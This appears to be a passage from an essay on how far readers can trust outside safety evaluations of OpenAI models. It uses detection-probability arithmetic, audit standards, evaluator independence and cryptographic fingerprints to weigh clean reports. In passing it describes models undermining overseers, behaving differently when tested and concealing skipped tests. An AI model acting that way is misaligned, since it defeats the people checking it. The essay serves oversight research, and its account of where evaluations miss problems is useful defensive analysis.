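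Next, suppose the problem is equally likely to be in any of several places, and Apollo may look in only a quarter of them. It would look in the right place at 50 of the 200 companies with the problem and catch 40. The other 160 would get clean reports along with the 800 healthy companies, and 160 out of 960 is about 17%. This clean report would therefore lower the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 17%, even though its main sentence might be word for word the same.

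The general formula is:

P(problem | clean report) = p(1 − sd) / (1 − psd)

Here p is the chance of a problem before the report, s is the chance that an existing problem lies within the scope, and d is the chance of detecting it there. Multiplying the odds of a problem by 1 − sd gives the same result more quickly. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 20 with full access and 1 to 5 with a quarter of it. A reader who started at even odds would end at 1 to 5 with full access and at 4 to 5 (a 44% chance) with a quarter of it.

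The calculation assumes that the problem is in only one place, that every place is equally likely, and that Apollo reports whatever it finds. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions about where the problem is. Every row starts from a 20% chance that a problem exists and uses the same 80% detection rate within the scope.

| What Apollo examines | Chance that the scope contains the problem | Chance of detection | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
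|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 80% | 5% |
| A quarter, with the problem equally likely anywhere | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| The quarter Apollo finds most suspicious | 60% | 48% | 12% |
| The quarter OpenAI is proudest of | 5% | 4% | 19% |
| A quarter, with the problem present everywhere | 100% | 80% | 5% |

A report with a narrow scope is therefore most likely to miss a local problem, such as one badly designed training task or one unmonitored system. But if a model tends to undermine its overseers wherever it works, a small sample of its work might be enough to reveal that tendency.

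False alarms would hardly change how far readers can trust a clean report, but they matter a lot for an alarming one. If Apollo wrongly raised the alarm at 10% of healthy companies, a clean report after full access would still leave about a 5% chance of a problem. But one alarm in three would be false (80 for every 160 real ones), so readers have reason to look for the evidence behind an alarming finding too.

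Nobody knows the real values. Apollo can estimate d by planting examples and counting how many it catches, while readers have to choose p themselves. Estimating s is hardest because it requires knowing how much Apollo didn't see, and Apollo and OpenAI's argument in December was essentially about s. The formula is more useful for comparing two reports than for putting an exact figure on either.

### What a financial auditor would do

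Accountants have long had rules for evidence that a client doesn't provide. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must change the opinion on the company's accounts. If the missing evidence could hide errors that are material (large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts) but confined to one area, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that gap. If the possible errors are material and pervasive (able to undermine the accounts as a whole), the auditor disclaims, or declines to give, an opinion.

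For example, an auditor who couldn't count the stock in one of a retailer's ten warehouses might qualify the opinion. If the retailer withheld most of its sales records, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion. An auditor who has enough evidence and finds that the accounts are badly wrong gives an adverse opinion, so readers can tell whether the auditor found serious errors or lacked the evidence to judge.

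When managers restrict access to evidence, the auditor first asks them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor raises it with the people who oversee them and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practical and legal, and otherwise decline to give an opinion.

Apollo could use this approach for its four claims. If OpenAI withheld the tasks from the last phase of a training run, Apollo could give a qualified verdict on training incentives that excluded that phase. If Apollo received no records of internal use, it should decline to give a verdict on the claim about internal use. An auditor in that position wouldn't be allowed to report only that it had found nothing wrong. Apollo already did something similar when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

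The parallel with auditing has limits. Auditors compare accounts with detailed rules and can express an error in money. No comparable rules exist for subversion, so Apollo would have to judge for itself whether a training phase it hadn't seen was a confined gap or a pervasive one. An auditor can also ask a bank to confirm a balance, but nobody outside OpenAI holds a second copy of its training records. And unlike account books, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

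Auditors also have more power. In many countries the law gives them a right to see a company's books. A disclaimer can frighten lenders or put the company in breach of its loan terms, so managers have a strong reason to hand over the missing records. OpenAI might be embarrassed if Apollo declined to give a verdict, but no lender or regulator is known to require one.

OpenAI could use the same comparison to defend its redactions. Investors rely on auditors' opinions even though auditors don't publish their evidence and professional rules require them to keep clients' information confidential. This is a reasonable point, but investors also rely on the checks on auditors. Auditors need licences, clients and investors can sometimes sue them, and in the United States a regulator inspects the firms that audit public companies. AI evaluators don't yet face similar checks, so their readers have more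 reason to want the evidence.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

A clean report means little if the evaluators would have kept quiet about a problem. Suppose Apollo had full access but only a 75% chance of clearly reporting a problem it found. The chance of a problem after a clean report would then be 9% instead of 5%. Evaluators can fail to report a problem clearly without lying, because a series of small wording changes can make a frightening result sound mild.

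Payment is the easiest conflict to check, although it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI is paying Apollo or Goodfire. Evaluators may also have commercial interests beyond the evaluation fee. Apollo Research's website invites visitors to try a tool called Watcher, and Transluce offers one called Docent for analysing how AI agents behave. There is nothing wrong with this, but if OpenAI is a customer for either tool, or is likely to become one, the evaluator should say so in its report.

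OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff is probably less of a problem than it looks. The International Atomic Energy Agency also needs a country's consent for each inspector it sends, partly so that the country can protect industrial secrets, and few people think this makes nuclear inspections worthless. A company could still use such a right to keep out awkward experts, but an evaluator can ease that worry by publishing how many people it proposed and how many the company rejected.

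OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Making evaluators wait before joining a competitor protects OpenAI's secrets, while making them wait before joining OpenAI protects readers from evaluators who are hoping for a job there. According to GovAI, US law requires certain senior bank examiners to wait one year before doing paid work for banks they examined, and senior audit staff to wait one year before taking senior financial posts at a client.

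Researchers move between these organisations. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in October, had helped found Apollo, and his account of his dismissal suggests that people who move may keep habits from their previous organisation. GovAI thinks excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical because few people have the right expertise. It therefore puts more weight on disclosure.

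US audit firms must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably affect their independence, both before they accept a client and every year afterwards. AI evaluators could do the same, but they would need to publish their disclosures to protect anyone other than OpenAI.

The wish to be invited back is harder to deal with because it affects even evaluators who take no money. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, so an evaluator that fell out with the company could lose access to many future models. GovAI wants evaluators to avoid payments and "other rewards" that depend on their findings, and an invitation can easily be such a reward. A company could remove much of the pressure by committing to the next assessment before the current one produces any findings. Transluce plans to return in 2027, but the details aren't final, so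 the plan doesn't give Transluce that protection.

An evaluator's past behaviour is some guide to how it handles this pressure. Apollo publicly complained about OpenAI less than three weeks into the pilot, which an organisation would be unlikely to do if its main aim were to be invited back. The complaint may be wrong, but it makes it less likely that Apollo would cover up a serious finding.

### Gaps the evaluators don't know about

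Meta-transparency can't cover gaps that Apollo doesn't know about. For example, there might be a log that nobody has mentioned, someone might have deleted part of a record before Apollo received it, or Apollo might have tested a slightly different version of the model from the one OpenAI's staff were using.

Conversations with employees are the usual way to discover such gaps, which is why Sydney Von Arx told NPR that they matter so much. They can still miss gaps even when staff are allowed to talk freely. GovAI warns that some employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see.

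Missing context can also change the meaning of an accurate result. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. People have posted many TikZ animals online, so the training data may have included similar drawings, which would make the result less impressive. Similarly, a model might pass Apollo's deception test because it had practised on similar questions. If Apollo hadn't seen the training data, it might not suspect this, and so wouldn't include it in its list of limitations.

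A short list of refused requests could therefore mean either that OpenAI was very open or that Apollo didn't know what to ask for. OpenAI could help by giving evaluators a full inventory of its training runs, monitors and logs, under code names if necessary. Apollo could then report that it had examined, say, three of 40 training runs, and readers could roughly estimate s. OpenAI could still leave something off the inventory, but that would be a false statement, which an employee or a later evaluator could expose.

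### What a second evaluator would add

A second evaluator adds more assurance if it searches material the first one didn't. In the example with a quarter of full access, a clean report from Apollo left a 17% chance of a problem. A clean report from a second, equally good evaluator that independently searched the same quarter would lower the chance only to 16%. If the second evaluator searched a different quarter, the chance would fall to 13%. Clean reports from four such evaluators, each covering a different quarter, would lower it to 5%.

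Two evaluators can also estimate how many incidents they have both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose Apollo finds 20 incidents and METR independently finds 15, with six on both lists. METR found six of Apollo's 20, or 30%. If its 15 are also about 30% of all incidents, the total is about 50. Together they have found 29, so about 21 remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. If both evaluators rely on the same monitors, they will tend to find the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low.

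OpenAI already has four evaluators, but they are studying different things, and neither Apollo's summary nor Transluce's announcement mentions whether they may share their findings with each other. OpenAI would risk little by allowing this, since it has already trusted each of them with confidential information.

A second evaluator could also check evidence that the public can't see. It would read the full version of Apollo's report and the redacted records, then publish only whether it agreed. US courts already use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where reviewers may examine source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office but can't take copies away, and someone logs each inspection. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer depend on one team's judgment.

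Publishing the agreement between OpenAI and Apollo would settle many open questions about its terms. Readers would still need Apollo's own account of its access to learn how the two sides behaved in practice.

### Checking secrets without publishing them

Some technical methods can confirm a fact about secret data without revealing the data. The simplest uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, but it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. OpenAI could publish a hash of its monitoring records every day, adding random data to the records first so that nobody could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. If Apollo later received the records, it could confirm that nobody had altered them since the hash was published.

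Fingerprints could also prevent a company from choosing a flattering sample. OpenAI would number all its agent sessions and publish a fingerprint of the whole set. Apollo would draw random numbers only after that, and ask for the sessions with those numbers. If OpenAI replaced an embarrassing session with a harmless one, the fingerprint would no longer match.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. OpenAI could prove that a monitor flagged exactly 12 sessions in the fingerprinted set while keeping the sessions secret. It could also prove that a model concealed skipped tests more often at a late checkpoint than at an early one, without revealing either rate. Such proofs are feasible for simple counts, but proving every step of a large model's computation takes far more computing power than running the model.

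Hardware can help protect the evaluators' own secrets, which people often overlook. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. Evaluators want to hide their tests because a developer that sees the questions might train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. Bucknall and colleagues link this risk to ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark whose makers tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles. They held back the fully private set because any puzzles they used had to pass through OpenAI's systems. Apollo has the same difficulty when it runs its tests on OpenAI's computers.

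One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to read. OpenAI would load the model and Apollo would load the test. The chip would run both and release only the score, with a digital signature confirming which program had run. Both sides would have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. The largest models also run on many chips, which makes them harder to protect this way.

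These methods can prove that a calculation is correct or that a file is unchanged, but not that OpenAI recorded everything in the first place. They also can't show whether a strange remark in a chain of thought was a plan or a joke, so people will still have to read the records and debate what they mean.

Daily fingerprints would be a sensible place to start because they take little effort and reveal no secrets. They would have helped in July, when OpenAI accidentally wiped the agents' message board. A fingerprint couldn't have restored the messages, but if OpenAI had listed the server's files when it took the fingerprint, an evaluator would have known that something was missing.
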